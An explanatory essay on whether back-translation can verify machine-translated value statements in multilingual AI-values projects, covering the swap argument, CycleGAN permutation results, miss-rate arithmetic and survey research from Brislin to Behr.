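# Back-translation as a check on how language models handle value statements: what a match proves

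## What is a back-translation check, and where is it used on value statements?

Back-translation is a way of checking a translation without being able to read it. One translator puts a text into another language, a second translator who has not seen the original puts the result back, and someone compares the two versions in the original language. If they agree, people usually conclude that the translation in the middle is sound. Either translator may be a person or a program. (Engineers who build machine-translation systems use the same word for a way of making training data, which is a different matter.)

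Back-translation comes from cross-cultural psychology, where researchers wanted to give the same questionnaire to people in several countries but often could not read the translations they had commissioned. Researchers who use the method commonly cite a 1970 study by the psychologist Richard Brislin.

Projects that ask the public about AI face the same difficulty on a larger scale. They collect value statements, meaning sentences in which a person says what matters, what is right, or how something, such as an AI system, ought to behave. The statements arrive in many languages, but the project team reads them in one working language, usually English, and often relies on machine translation. If nobody on the team reads Hindi or Korean, a round trip looks like an easy way to check whether the English can be trusted.

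### The procedure

The original text is x. The forward step F produces the forward translation under test, y = F(x). The return step B then produces the back-translation, x′ = B(y) = B(F(x)).

The last part is the comparer, which takes the pair (x, x′) and either passes or flags it. The comparer can be a person, a language model instructed to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, or a formula that scores how many words the two texts share or how close they are in some numerical representation of meaning. If the comparer uses a score s, the team also has to choose a threshold t, and the pair passes if s(x, x′) ≥ t. Raising t catches more real changes of meaning but also flags more harmless rewording, such as "kids" for "children".

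The comparer sees the original and the back-translation but never y, the translation that the project will use, print and count. The comparer therefore has to infer the verdict on y from the other two texts. The method's whole appeal is that the team doesn't need to find someone who reads both languages, but this indirectness also means that a pass needs interpreting.

A back-translation check bears on the quality of a translation, but at most indirectly on how the translated question performs when real respondents answer it. Harkness, Dorer and Mohler (2016) separate the two in their guidelines on assessing survey translations. Good translation does not guarantee good performance, since a well-translated question may still suit educated respondents better than less educated ones who speak the same language.

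Here is an example, constructed for illustration and not taken from any project's data. A German participant writes a sentence about how an AI should treat parents, and the project translates it into English and back:

- x, the original: "Eine KI sollte Eltern nicht widersprechen" (an AI should not contradict parents)
- y, the forward translation: "An AI must not contradict parents"
- x′, the back-translation: "Eine KI sollte Eltern nicht widersprechen"

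The two German sentences are identical, so any comparer will pass the pair at any threshold. But the English sentence, which is the one the project counts, is wrong. It translates "sollte nicht", which gives advice and leaves room for exceptions (such as when a parent is about to give a child the wrong medicine), as "must not", a prohibition that a German speaker would normally write as "darf nicht".

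### The place of translation in the pipeline

A multilingual project of this kind collects statements, translates them into the working language, and then sorts, summarises and counts them. The effect of one wrong word in the translation depends on how the later steps use it.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes those later steps on Remesh, a commercial platform where participants write answers to open questions and vote on one another's answers. Machine-learning models predict how much each participant would agree with each response to a question. The main model combines a language model with a latent factor model, a statistical model that explains people's votes by a few hidden dimensions. The platform uses these predictions to approximate each participant's ranking of all the responses. Language models also classify the sentiment of responses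 and summarise both the representative responses and the whole conversation.

Suppose these steps run on an English translation of the German participant's sentence. The models estimate who would agree with a ban on contradicting parents, and that estimate may well differ from the one for the same statement phrased as advice. If the statement ranks as representative, a summary may report that participants want a prohibition. A team that sorts statements into firm rules and preferences will misclassify this one as a firm rule. None of these steps prompts anyone to check the original German.

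The error can affect more than the project's own report. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research lab, runs Global Dialogues, a recurring conversation about AI with people in more than 70 countries. Its research director, Zarinah Agnew, describes plans to use the answers as ground truth for benchmarks that measure how well a language model predicts the responses of particular demographic groups. A model that correctly predicted "should not" would then lose marks if the answer had been mistranslated as "must not". The data is also open, and the organisation's *Global Dialogues Challenge* invited outsiders to build on it, so any translation errors carry over into their work.

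### Outgoing and incoming text

Text crosses the language barrier in both directions in such a project, and the check works differently in each.

Outgoing text, such as questions, prompts and instructions, starts in the working language. An English-speaking team writes a question, has it translated into German and back, and compares the two English versions, so the team doesn't need to know German. The psychologists wanted the method for this kind of text, and large surveys produce a great deal of it. One example is the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the survey's organisers translate the questionnaire into every language that is the first language of 15% or more of a country's population, and the latest wave had more than 50 translations.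 For questions that appeared in earlier waves, countries reuse the earlier translation so that changes in wording don't cause changes in the answers over time. Any mistake in the old translation also remains, which may distort comparisons between countries while leaving the trend within one country intact. Research on language models also has outgoing text, such as the English dictionary of moral words that Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) put into other languages with translation and back-translation in *One Model, Many Morals*.

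Incoming text, such as value statements written in answer to open questions, starts in the participant's language. Here x is German, y is English and x′ is German again. Comparing x with x′ requires German, so the English-speaking team can no longer do it. A bilingual colleague could, but could also judge the translation directly by comparing x with y, without the round trip. The check saves labour on incoming text only if the comparison is done by someone who reads German but not English, or by a formula or model that handles German.

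Translating from English to German and back does not test the translation of incoming German statements, although a team without German readers can judge the result. If F translates German to English and B translates English to German, the check on an incoming German statement x compares x with B(F(x)), while the check on an outgoing English sentence e compares e with F(B(e)). Both checks use the same two systems, but the second tests B's German output and uses F only to translate it back for inspection. A system may also do better in one direction than in the other. The inputs differ too, because the team's questions are edited sentences by people who knew that a translation would follow, while participants write quickly, in dialect, with spelling mistakes and idioms.

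A more tempting version starts from the translated statement, y. The team translates y into German and back, then compares the result with y. This uses the right statement but leaves the participant's own sentence out of the comparison. In the constructed example, the return step turns "An AI must not contradict parents" into "Eine KI sollte Eltern nicht widersprechen", and the forward step turns that back into "An AI must not contradict parents". The English matches perfectly, as it would have if the return step had produced the correct "darf nicht". Any English sentence that comes back unchanged would pass, even one unrelated to what the participant wrote.

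| Route | Languages the comparer reads | Translation under test |
|---|---|---|
| Question: English → German → English | English | The German question |
| Statement: German → English → German | German | The English statement |
| Translated statement: English → German → English | English | A new German text that nobody will use |

On live platforms, participants vote on one another's statements, so a statement written in German is also translated for readers of other languages. With seven languages, each statement has up to six translations, and there are 42 possible translation directions (7 × 6). A round trip through English tests only the English translation. An Arabic speaker votes on the Arabic version, which may or may not share any faults in the English one.

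### What the projects document

Global Dialogues is a good case because it is multilingual, concerns AI and collects open answers. It recruits participants through Prolific, a company that finds people for research, and runs the conversations on Remesh. The fullest account of the workflow comes from Prolific, in Banks (2025), *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, which reports a round of about 1,000 participants every two months. Banks says that the questions are automatically translated into seven languages and that people adapt them culturally. He also mentions a pilot with 20 participants for the first round, which tested timing, question flow and technical integration. He says the platform automatically translates the answers so that people in seven language groups can read and react to one another, but he mentions no check on those translations.

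So people checked the questions before they went out, but for the answers, which are the value statements, the account mentions only the machine. The difference is understandable, since a native speaker can go over a few dozen questions in advance, whereas a thousand people type their answers during the session and others have to vote on them within minutes.

Remesh's own descriptions fit this account. Remesh's *Unlock Agile Global Insights* explains that the client writes the discussion guide in one language and the platform translates it into the others, up to ten in a conversation. Moderators see responses in their chosen language as they arrive, and the client exports a translated data set at the end. It says the feature preserves cultural nuance and emotional detail. Remesh's *Multi-Language Conversations*, which announced the same feature, is more careful. It calls the translations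 highly accurate but concedes that it is "impossible to get 100% accuracy and capture cultural nuances", and suggests that native speakers translate the guides and findings for work that needs the highest integrity. Neither description includes a back-translation step.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* page describes the purpose, partners and planned uses of the data but doesn't mention translation. The project may well check the translated answers internally, or describe a check on the separate methodology page it referred to when a reader asked about methods. The descriptions by the organisation and its two partners show that people read participants' answers through machine translation, but they give no error rate for it.

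The quotations published in Agnew show why a reader might want a back-translation check. Agnew lists answers to a question about what an AI had said or done to seem conscious or emotionally understanding, each with the number of participants who agreed. In one, "it" started slowly changing its tone (49 agreed). In another, "he" says he understands human feelings (39), and in a third, "she" understood exactly what the participant meant (34). The participants who wrote "he" or "she" may think of their chatbot that way, which would be interesting in a study of how the public relates to AI. Or they may have written in languages where the word for a chatbot or an assistant has a grammatical gender, and the translation kept it. Agnew prints the answers only in English, so a reader cannot tell which explanation is right.

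*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a set of dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in which native speakers had a larger part. The team drafted its prompts in English, ran them through Google Translate and had native speakers refine the result. It also used a language-model pipeline to turn participants' statements into collective ones, and tested the pipeline with various mixtures of English and translated instructions. Native speakers, who did not know which version had produced which set, chose the set that best reflected the content, culture and language of the original statements. In the joint Hebrew, Arabic and English stage, native speakers were to check that the final collective statements were consistent across the three languages and with the participants' original statements. This review has people who know the language go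 back to the source, a step that back-translation is meant to make unnecessary. But it covers only a short list of final statements, in three languages rather than seventy.

*What 81,000 people want from AI*, published by the AI developer Anthropic in March 2026, is based on interviews that its model Claude held with 80,508 users in 159 countries. Participants used their own languages, 70 in total. Classifiers built on Claude then assigned each interview one main hope and any number of concerns, and the study rated each transcript's sentiment towards AI from 1 to 7. The article compares countries by the share of people at 5 or above (67% worldwide). If a model read polite hedging as lukewarm in one language and as good manners in another, it would produce a difference between countries. The article gives no evidence that this happened. It also does not explain whether the classifiers read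 the original words or an English translation, or how the team checked the English quotations; it leaves the details of its methods to an appendix.

If the classifiers read an English translation, a team can translate it back into Korean and compare the result with the original. If they read the Korean directly and output an English label such as "financial independence", there is no translated statement to send back. The count then depends directly on the model's interpretation of the Korean, and back-translation could check only the quotations.

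## What follows logically when the text comes back unchanged?

When a statement comes back unchanged, the team learns that the return step reversed the forward step. It still can't tell whether the forward step was right, because it has observed only the two steps combined, B(F(x)). In the German example above, the return step happened to reverse a single error. The same thing can happen to every statement in a collection, so that they all pass even though every translation is wrong.

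### The swap argument

Suppose that T translates perfectly from the participants' language into English and R translates perfectly back, so that R(T(x)) = x for every statement x. Let σ be a rule that swaps statements one for one: it replaces each statement with one from the same collection and never uses the same replacement twice. The inverse rule, σ⁻¹, undoes the swap. These parts are enough to build two faulty translators:

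- F(x) = T(σ(x)), which swaps the statement and then translates the result perfectly
- B(y) = σ⁻¹(R(y)), which translates perfectly back and then undoes the swap

Their round trip is

B(F(x)) = σ⁻¹(R(T(σ(x)))) = σ⁻¹(σ(x)) = x

Every statement comes back unchanged. But F(x) is the correct translation of σ(x), so it is a wrong translation of x whenever x and σ(x) differ in meaning. If σ replaces every statement with one that means something else, every translation is wrong, but the collection still gets a perfect score.

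A swap can also be small. Spanish distinguishes "igualdad" (equality, where everyone gets the same) from "equidad" (equity, where people get what their situation requires), and the difference matters a good deal to someone writing about how an AI should allocate hospital beds. Suppose σ exchanges these two words and leaves everything else alone. In this constructed example, the project gets:

| Participant writes | Project reads | Back-translation |
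|---|---|---|
| "La IA debería promover la igualdad" | "AI should promote equity" | "La IA debería promover la igualdad" |
| "La IA debería promover la equidad" | "AI should promote equality" | "La IA debería promover la equidad" |

If 300 participants write the sentence about "igualdad" and 100 write the one about "equidad", the project will report that equity was three times as popular as equality, even though all 400 statements pass the check. People reading the English won't become suspicious either, because both sentences are fluent and are things people say.

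If the return step always gives the same output for the same input, and it restores every original in a batch, then the forward step can't have given two different originals the same translation, because the return step couldn't have told them apart. This is weaker than proving the translations correct. The forward step kept "igualdad" and "equidad" distinct even though it used the wrong word for each.

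This guarantee covers only the statements in the batch, and only if all of them come back unchanged. In the German example, suppose the forward step turns both "sollte nicht" (should not) and "darf nicht" (must not) into "must not", while the return step always turns "must not" into "sollte nicht". The statement with "sollte nicht" passes, although its translation is wrong. A statement with "darf nicht" comes back changed, so a careful comparer flags it, although its translation is right.

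### The same ambiguity in systems that learn without translations

Machine-learning researchers know this problem from systems that learn to translate without seeing any correct translations. Such a system receives two unmatched collections, such as English sentences and French sentences, and has to work out how the two correspond.

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017) introduced CycleGAN, a method for translating pictures without paired examples. The paper points out that a network can match inputs to outputs at random and still produce outputs that look just like the target collection. To narrow the possibilities, it adds a requirement called cycle consistency, under which a second network has to turn each output back into the original picture. CycleGAN uses this round trip as a training goal rather than a check.

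Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved that the requirement still allows swaps. Their proof has the same form as the argument above. If a swap is added before the forward network and its inverse after the return network, a perfect training score stays perfect. Because CycleGAN also compares its outputs with the target collection as a whole, the swap must not change how common each item is. Exchanging two equally common items meets this condition.

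They also showed that a network can learn such a swap in practice. They trained CycleGAN to translate a collection of handwritten digits into itself, and it learned to permute the digits, for instance turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s, even though the natural solution is to leave every digit alone.

Value projects can't rely on the condition about frequency to detect a swap. To recognize that "equity" appears suspiciously often in the English, a team would have to know how many participants care about equity, which is what the project is meant to find out.

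The closest counterpart in text comes from Guerin, Steinert-Threlkeld and Chemla (2024), in *The Impact of Syntactic and Semantic Proximity on Machine Translation with Back-Translation*. They invented pairs of languages with the same grammar but entirely different vocabularies of 1,374 words each, and trained a translation system on 100,000 unmatched sentences from each language. Much of the training consisted of getting sentences back intact after a round trip. On BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a text's wording overlaps with a reference, the system's round trips scored above 70 in every run, but its actual translations scored below 7. It nearly always chose the same wrong word for a given word, as if it had learned something close to a swapped dictionary.

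In a further experiment, the sentences in each language came from two topics, each with its own vocabulary. When the topics were equally common, the system put about 35% of the words in the right topic in two training runs and about 65% in two others, which suggests that how it matched the topics was largely luck. With a 30/70 split, the runs tended towards the right match. Guerin and colleagues warn that topic frequency could mislead a system if cultures discuss the topics in different proportions. Cultures may well differ in this way when they discuss values.

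These experiments show that a swap is possible, but not that a commercial translation service is likely to contain a large one. Widely used systems learn from huge numbers of human translations, which tie "igualdad" directly to "equality". When such translations are missing, isolated wrong pairings do occur in real languages. The system in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2017) translated the French "octobre" as "May". In *Bilex Rx* (2023), Jones, Caswell and colleagues describe an Oromo sentence about pie that was translated into English as one about sandwiches. They explain that models trained on little or no translated text confuse words that appear in similar contexts. Value words such as "fairness" and "justice" also appear in similar contexts. Neither paper tested whether translating back would have restored the original word, so the examples establish only the forward half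 of a swap.

Information from outside the loop resolves the ambiguity. When Guerin and colleagues added 1,000 correctly matched sentence pairs to the training, the translation score for one language pair rose from 2.5 to 96. Training on the same 1,000 pairs without the round trip gave a score of only about 31, so the round trip was useful once the matched pairs had established which words correspond.

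Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, proved that one correct pair can be enough to identify the right mapping under certain conditions. The outputs have to match the target collection, and each feature of the input may influence only a limited part of the output. The theorem applies to smooth, invertible mappings between continuous data such as images, so checking one Spanish sentence doesn't show that the rest are correct. Even where the theorem applies, someone has to supply at least one pair known to be correct.

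### Why a mismatch is ambiguous too

If a pass doesn't prove that the translation is right, a flag doesn't prove that it is wrong either. Suppose a participant wrote "igualdad". Even if the comparer never makes a mistake, there are four possibilities:

| English translation | Back-translation | Result | Location of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| "equality" (right) | "igualdad" | Pass | None |
| "equity" (wrong) | "igualdad" | Pass | Both steps |
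| "equality" (right) | "equidad" | Flag | Return step |
| "equity" (wrong) | "equidad" | Flag | Forward step |

The team sees only the original, the back-translation and the result, so it can't tell the two passes apart, or the two flags.

*Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) gives real examples from a free online translator. "Select this link to look at our home page" became quite acceptable Italian but came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page", so anyone judging by the English would wrongly have blamed the Italian translation. But the idiom "tit for tat" became the meaningless Portuguese "melharuco para o tat" and still came back as "tit for tat".

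The comparer may also have caused the mismatch. Somers points out that even two human translators would not be expected to reproduce the original word for word. The comparer therefore has to decide which differences matter, and one that is too strict will flag a correct translation.

People don't fully agree on whether a sentence has kept its meaning after back-translation. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, had language models translate 100 English sentences into 29 languages and back, and used three of the tested models to score how much of the meaning had survived. On a sample of 300 round trips, the average of the three models' scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the average of three professional annotators' scores. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.69 and the models' was 0.82. Both groups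 compared the original English with the back-translated English. Burkert and colleagues also concede that their benchmark can't rule out that errors in the two directions cancel, and that it can't identify the direction in which a problem arose.

A flag therefore justifies reviewing a statement, but it is a poor reason to delete one. A project that deleted every flagged statement would lose some that were translated correctly, and probably more of them from languages where the translation back into the original language is unreliable.

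### The check as a diagnostic test

From logic alone, the team can conclude only that wrong translations can pass. To know how far to trust a pass, the team also needs to know how often wrong translations pass. The calculation is the same as for the chance that a patient has a disease despite a negative test result.

Let w be the share of translations that are wrong, m the miss rate (the share of wrong translations that pass) and a the false alarm rate (the share of correct translations that the comparer flags). Out of all statements, a share wm is wrong and passes, and a share (1 − w)(1 − a) is correct and passes. So the share of passed statements that are wrong is

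wm / (wm + (1 − w)(1 − a))

Take 1,000 statements, 100 of them with wrong translations, and a false alarm rate of 0.2. These numbers are illustrative. Of the 900 correct translations, 180 get flagged and 720 pass, whatever the miss rate is. The rest depends on m:

| Miss rate m | Wrong translations that pass | All that pass | Share of passes that are wrong | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
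| 0.1 | 10 | 730 | 1.4% | 33% (90 of 270) |
| 0.7 | 70 | 790 | 8.9% | 14% (30 of 210) |
| 0.8 | 80 | 800 | 10% | 10% (20 of 200) |

With a miss rate of 0.1, the check is worth having because it reduces errors from 10% of all statements to 1.4% of those that pass. With a miss rate of 0.7, it barely helps, reducing errors only to 8.9% while giving the team 210 flags to deal with. At 0.8, the check is useless because wrong translations pass exactly as often as correct ones. This happens whenever m = 1 − a. If m is higher than that, a statement that passed is more likely to be wrong than one nobody checked.

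The starting share w also matters. If the team applies the same check to a language that the system translates worse, with 300 wrong statements out of 1,000, then 30 of the 590 passed statements are wrong (5.1%) at a miss rate of 0.1, and 210 of 770 (27%) at a miss rate of 0.7. A pass in one language may thus be much weaker evidence than a pass in another, even if the check works equally well in both. If only 10 translations in 1,000 are wrong, fewer than 1% of the passed statements will be wrong even at a miss rate of 0.7, which can make the check look effective when the low error rate is due to the translator.

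The team can't calculate m from its own results, because it observes only the number of passes, which depends on three unknowns. Suppose 790 of 1,000 statements pass. That count would result from 100 wrong translations, a miss rate of 0.7 and a false alarm rate of 0.2. It would also result if every translation were correct and the comparer raised 210 false alarms, or if 500 translations were wrong and right and wrong translations both passed 79% of the time. In that last case, half of the translations that passed would be wrong. If all 1,000 pass, the translations may all be right, or there may be a complete swap, with w = 1 and m = 1. Repeating the same round trip doesn't help, because a text that came back unchanged will go through the same steps again.

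A pass is only as reliable as the team's evidence that the check rarely misses errors. That evidence has to come from translations with known errors, which the team can plant itself. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) did this with machinery manuals. When a translation weakened "must" to "should" or "may", the check missed the error 6% of the time with one back-translator and 70% of the time with another.

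Another option is to have someone judge the translations directly. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested back-translation on 3,000 English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, after a panel had identified the major errors. Flagging the worst-scoring fifth caught 139 of them, or 67%. By the formula above, about 2.8% of the translations that passed still had a major error, compared with 6.9% of all translations before the check. Calculating these rates required the panel's verdicts, and the rates don't carry over to other collections because the sample deliberately included many risky passages.

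*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) is more optimistic about current language models. It argues that models which follow instructions well tend to translate an awkward or overly literal sentence as it stands instead of improving it, so errors remain visible on return and the classical objections become much weaker. In the terms used here, it claims that m is low for such models. This may be true for many kinds of error, but if both steps share the same wrong pairing, their errors would still cancel out, however faithfully each step follows its instructions. And the researchers noticed this behaviour by reading the intermediate translations.

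## What did survey researchers find when they examined back-translation?

Survey researchers have some evidence on how often back-translation fails as a check, but less than its popularity would suggest. The oldest comes from the paper that made the method popular, *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (Brislin, 1970). Brislin had 94 bilingual students at the University of Guam translate or back-translate six essays, and tried five ways of judging whether a translation was equivalent to the original. Coulthard (2013), a medical translator who wants researchers to give up back-translation, describes the experiment step by step in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*, including the results that favour the method.

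### Brislin's experiment on Guam

Each student spoke English and either Korean or one of nine Austronesian languages, such as Chamorro or Palauan. Brislin thought languages so unlike English would give the method a hard test. The essays were about 300 words long and covered fine art, child rearing, and race and intelligence, with an easier and a harder version for each subject. Coulthard reports that there was also a third, still harder version, which the students couldn't begin to translate. One student translated each essay out of English, and another translated it back.

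The five ways of judging equivalence were:

- English readers compare the original with the back-translation and write down every difference that might change the meaning. This is the back-translation check itself.
- Bilingual readers compare the original directly with the translation and write down the same kind of difference.
- People read either the translation or the back-translation and answer factual questions about it.
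- People carry out a task by following translated instructions.
- Bilingual people fill in a questionnaire in one language, the other or a mixture, and the researcher compares their answers.

Brislin and a woman who spoke English and Spanish compared 90 back-translations with their originals. According to Coulthard, their error counts agreed well, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.93 depending on the type of essay. They agreed less about which errors there were, as only 51% to 64% of the errors on the longer list also appeared on the shorter one. Two comparers can therefore rank essays in much the same order while disagreeing about particular sentences, which is a difficulty for a project whose statements are often a single sentence.

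These two readers worked without the translations, so it was an open question whether their error counts had anything to do with translation quality. Coulthard reproduces the correlations with the other measures:

| Measure | Text people read | Correlation with the back-translation error count |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that bilingual readers found | Translation | 0.58 |
| Mistakes in answering factual questions | Back-translation | 0.76 |
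| Mistakes in answering factual questions | Translation | −0.02 |

The correlation of 0.58 is moderate. Squaring it gives 0.34, so the back-translation count accounts for about a third of the variation in the errors that bilingual readers found. Brislin sensibly concluded that a good back-translation depends on a good translation, though not perfectly, and that a poor result can come from either the translation or the back-translation.

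The figure of −0.02 looks much worse for the method. The error count predicted how well people understood the back-translation, but not how well Chamorro and Palauan readers understood the translation. The questions may have been too easy, as Brislin suspected. Readers made two mistakes or fewer on most of the 20 translated essays, which left little variation to predict. Even the errors that bilingual readers found directly in the translation hardly predicted these answers (0.15), so the 0.58 is probably the fairer measure of the method.

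The experiment also produced a clear false alarm. Coulthard reports that one Palauan set had the fewest errors when bilingual readers examined the translation, and people answered questions about it well, but its back-translation was very poor. Brislin decided not to hire that back-translator again. He could tell that the back-translator was at fault only because someone had read the Palauan translation itself.

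### What the translations that passed could show

For the last two tests, Brislin used new texts that had passed back-translation. In one, students translated instructions for making a picture from blue and green paper into three island languages, others translated them back, and a comparison found no errors. Thirty people then followed the instructions, half of them in English and half in their own language. Coulthard reports that nobody made more than one of eight possible mistakes, even among the Palauans, whose language uses one word for both colours.

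The other test used the Marlowe-Crowne scale, a 33-item questionnaire that measures how far people describe themselves in a flattering light. It went through three rounds of translation into Chamorro and back, with new translators each time, which took more than 200 hours in total. Eighty bilingual students then answered it in English, in Chamorro or in one of two versions that alternated between the languages. Coulthard reports that the four groups' average scores all fell between 13.95 and 14.45. In the two mixed-language groups, the number of students who answered "true" to each item in English had a correlation of 0.89 with the number who did so in Chamorro.

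Brislin concluded that the error count predicts which translations will work in practice. His results show only that the translations that passed the check worked, at least for people who also knew English and could perhaps guess the English behind an awkward Chamorro sentence. He assumed that a translation that had failed the check would have done badly, but he never gave one to anyone, so the experiment can't show what share of bad translations the check misses.

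Brislin did find some errors that back-translation had missed. Before the last round, he played a recording of the Chamorro questionnaire to ten students who spoke the language but couldn't read it. Their responses led to a few more changes, although the text had already been through two rounds of back-translation. His explanation, which Coulthard quotes, was that some back-translators had probably made good sense of passages that contained several errors.

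Brislin had named this possibility at the start of the paper as one of three reasons why a good back-translation might hide a bad translation. Another was that both translators may follow the same rule for a pair of words that are not equivalent, such as "amigo" and "friend". Hanson, in *Equivalence in Cross Cultural Research*, makes a similar point about the German "Freund", which people generally treat as equivalent to both words, although Germans reserve it for a very few close, long-standing companions. If both translators learned at school that "Freund" means "friend", the word will come back unchanged however many times the text is translated back and forth.

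The remaining reason was that a forward translator may keep the grammatical structure of the original, which makes the text easy to turn back into English. But people who speak only the target language may find such a translation hard to understand, and Brislin called it worthless for questioning them.

### Why the good results don't transfer to participants' statements

Brislin also studied which translations went wrong. Bilingual readers found an average of 7.6 errors in the Palauan translations and 1.8 in the Chamorro ones. Coulthard reports that Brislin attributed this at least partly to the translators' English, since 13 of the 20 Chamorro translators had completed a two-semester English composition course with at least a C, compared with 4 of the 20 Palauans. Brislin left two Palauan sets out of one analysis because several of the essays were almost incomprehensible. Coulthard argues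 from this that back-translation detects poor command of a language rather than poor translation. That distinction may be too simple, but it is consistent with back-translation being better at catching incompetence than subtle mistakes.

The subject of the essays also mattered. Those on race and intelligence had the fewest errors, and those on art had the most. Brislin had expected the race essays to be hardest because the topic would touch the students personally. He suggested that the students knew the race debate from an introductory psychology course, while the art essays were unfamiliar and full of detail. So a controversial subject needn't be hard to translate, which is mildly encouraging for value projects, although an essay about intelligence research is very different from a hurried sentence about what an AI should do.

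A bigger difference is that Brislin controlled the original text. He recommended writing English that was easy to translate, and by 1980 his advice had grown to twelve rules, which Coulthard lists. The rules include keeping sentences under 16 words and avoiding metaphors, verb forms with "could", "would" and "should", and vague words such as "probably" and "frequently".

These rules exclude much of the language people use to state values. A participant who writes that an AI "should probably" defer to parents breaks one rule with "should" and another with "probably". A survey team can rewrite its own question as a plain factual one, but it can't ask a thousand participants to avoid "should" in their statements.

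If a text still came back changed, Brislin allowed researchers to revise the original as well as the translation, a practice known as decentering. The English version of the Marlowe-Crowne scale went through several such revisions before the two versions matched. Decentering is legitimate when the aim is two questionnaires that work alike, but for incoming text it would mean editing what the participant said until it became translatable. The good results on Guam are therefore weak evidence about a single round trip on a sentence that must not be changed, because the team could adapt its texts until they passed.

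### Large differences in quality

The method has a better record when translations differ greatly. In *Evaluating Language Translations*, Sinaiko and Brislin (1973) ranked three Vietnamese translations of the same material from a US Army helicopter manual by the number of errors in their back-translations. A Vietnamese linguist who read the English and the three translations directly ranked them in the same order.

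They then gave the translations to 68 Vietnamese airmen who were learning helicopter maintenance, and asked each man ten questions about the one he had read:

| Errors in the back-translation | Average number of correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Fewest | 6.1 |
| More | 4.3 |
| Most | 2.6 |

These differences are large enough to matter to someone using the translation to repair a helicopter. The result supports the method more than the −0.02 on Guam did, and it suggests that back-translation can distinguish a usable translation from a bad one. But Sinaiko and Brislin tested only three translations, which they had chosen to differ in quality. They also counted errors over whole passages, where an occasional miss or false alarm makes little difference to the total. In a check of one value statement, a single miss may make the whole result wrong.

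Sinaiko and Brislin also considered back-translation insufficient on its own. They warned that a good back-translator can "correct" a poor translation, and advised researchers always to add another method, such as questions that test whether readers have understood the text. They also pointed out that their error counts did not measure how dangerous an error would be in practice.

### How the method spread

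Brislin's 1970 paper cited a review of 80 articles, by him and three colleagues, which found that few researchers tested their translations systematically. Coulthard counted 1,765 works on Google Scholar that had cited the paper by 2011.

Brislin's method spread in a reduced form. His 1970 paper ends with a seven-step procedure that includes testing the translation on speakers of the target language, asking a bilingual person to examine it critically and comparing the answers that bilingual people give in each language. Brislin also wrote that researchers can't depend on back-translation alone. But Coulthard notes that his 1986 chapter on the subject no longer discussed the direct comparison of translation and original, the factual questions, the practical tasks or the test with bilingual groups. Coulthard also finds four different procedures in the 1970 paper, so a researcher who reports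 translating a questionnaire "as per Brislin (1970)" hasn't told readers which procedure the team followed.

*Instrument translation process*, a review of methods in nursing research, shows how people used it. Adding up its categories, 38 of the 47 studies used back-translation:

| Procedure | Studies |
|---|---|
| Back-translation with no further test | 13 |
| Back-translation and a monolingual test | 18 |
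| Back-translation and a bilingual test | 3 |
| Back-translation and both tests | 4 |
| Forward translation with a test | 7 |
| Forward translation only | 2 |

About a third of the studies that used back-translation (13 of 38) relied on it without the further testing that Brislin recommended. Dept writes in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys* that people often forget Brislin also described the method's shortcomings.

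### The 2012 European Quality of Life Survey

Decades later, survey researchers still had little data on how back-translation performed in a real survey. In *Assessing the use of back translation*, Behr (2017) used records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey, whose organisers had documented this step. Behr could therefore test the method separately from the person who compared the back-translation with the original.

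Behr had additional people repeat the comparison between the original questionnaire and the back-translation, then compared their findings with the official ones. The readers differed in which supposed flaws they found, even though the texts were the same. This fits the overlap of 51% to 64% on Guam. Whether a translation passes therefore depends partly on who compares the texts.

Behr had native speakers check the translation itself and compared their findings with the back-translation results. The back-translation uncovered some real problems, but it also raised quite a few false alarms and missed many other problems. Behr considers the missed problems the more serious fault. A team can clear up a false alarm by asking someone who knows the language, but it has no reason to ask about a problem it hasn't seen.

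Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, give three examples from the study, with German as the target language:

| English original | Back-translation from German | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Charities, with "campaigning" as an example of their activities | "election campaigning" | Real error found |
| "I have felt downhearted and depressed" | "I've felt low and depressed" | Error missed |
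| Social activities of "a club, society or an association" | Social activities of "an association, a collective or a federation" | False alarm |

In the example about charities, the German translator had written "Wahlkampf", which means an election campaign. The question would have puzzled someone who volunteers to campaign for an animal shelter. An English reader could see the error at once because it changed the topic of the sentence and the back-translator reproduced it faithfully.

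The missed error is closer to what happens with value statements. The German version translated "depressed" as "depressiv". Behr and Hanke list the error without further explanation, but the likely problem is that "depressiv" suggests the illness, while English speakers also say "depressed" when they have had a bad week. A German who has merely felt low may reject the statement. The back-translator was not careless in choosing "depressed", the obvious English word. But because that word covers both meanings, the comparer could not see the problem by reading the two English versions.

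In the false alarm, the German translation was acceptable, but the back-translation has "collective" and "federation" where the original has "club" and "society". The translation back into English introduced these strange words, which made it look as if the meaning had changed seriously. Languages divide up such organisations differently, so a translator who has to find three English words for three German ones can easily choose the wrong ones.

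These results depend on the judgement of native speakers, who can also be wrong or disagree. But unlike the people comparing two English versions, they had read the text that respondents would see.

### Experiments that compare methods

To show which procedure produces better translations, researchers have to do more than find errors. They have to translate the same questionnaire in different ways and compare the results, which they have rarely done. In 2019, Behr and Hanke still described a lack of empirical data. They cited two experiments, both on health questionnaires. One was a randomised study of methods for translating a rheumatoid arthritis questionnaire into Swedish. The other was a 2015 experiment by Epstein and colleagues on the Health Education Impact Questionnaire. The title of their paper gives the result as "expert committee, not back-translation, added value".

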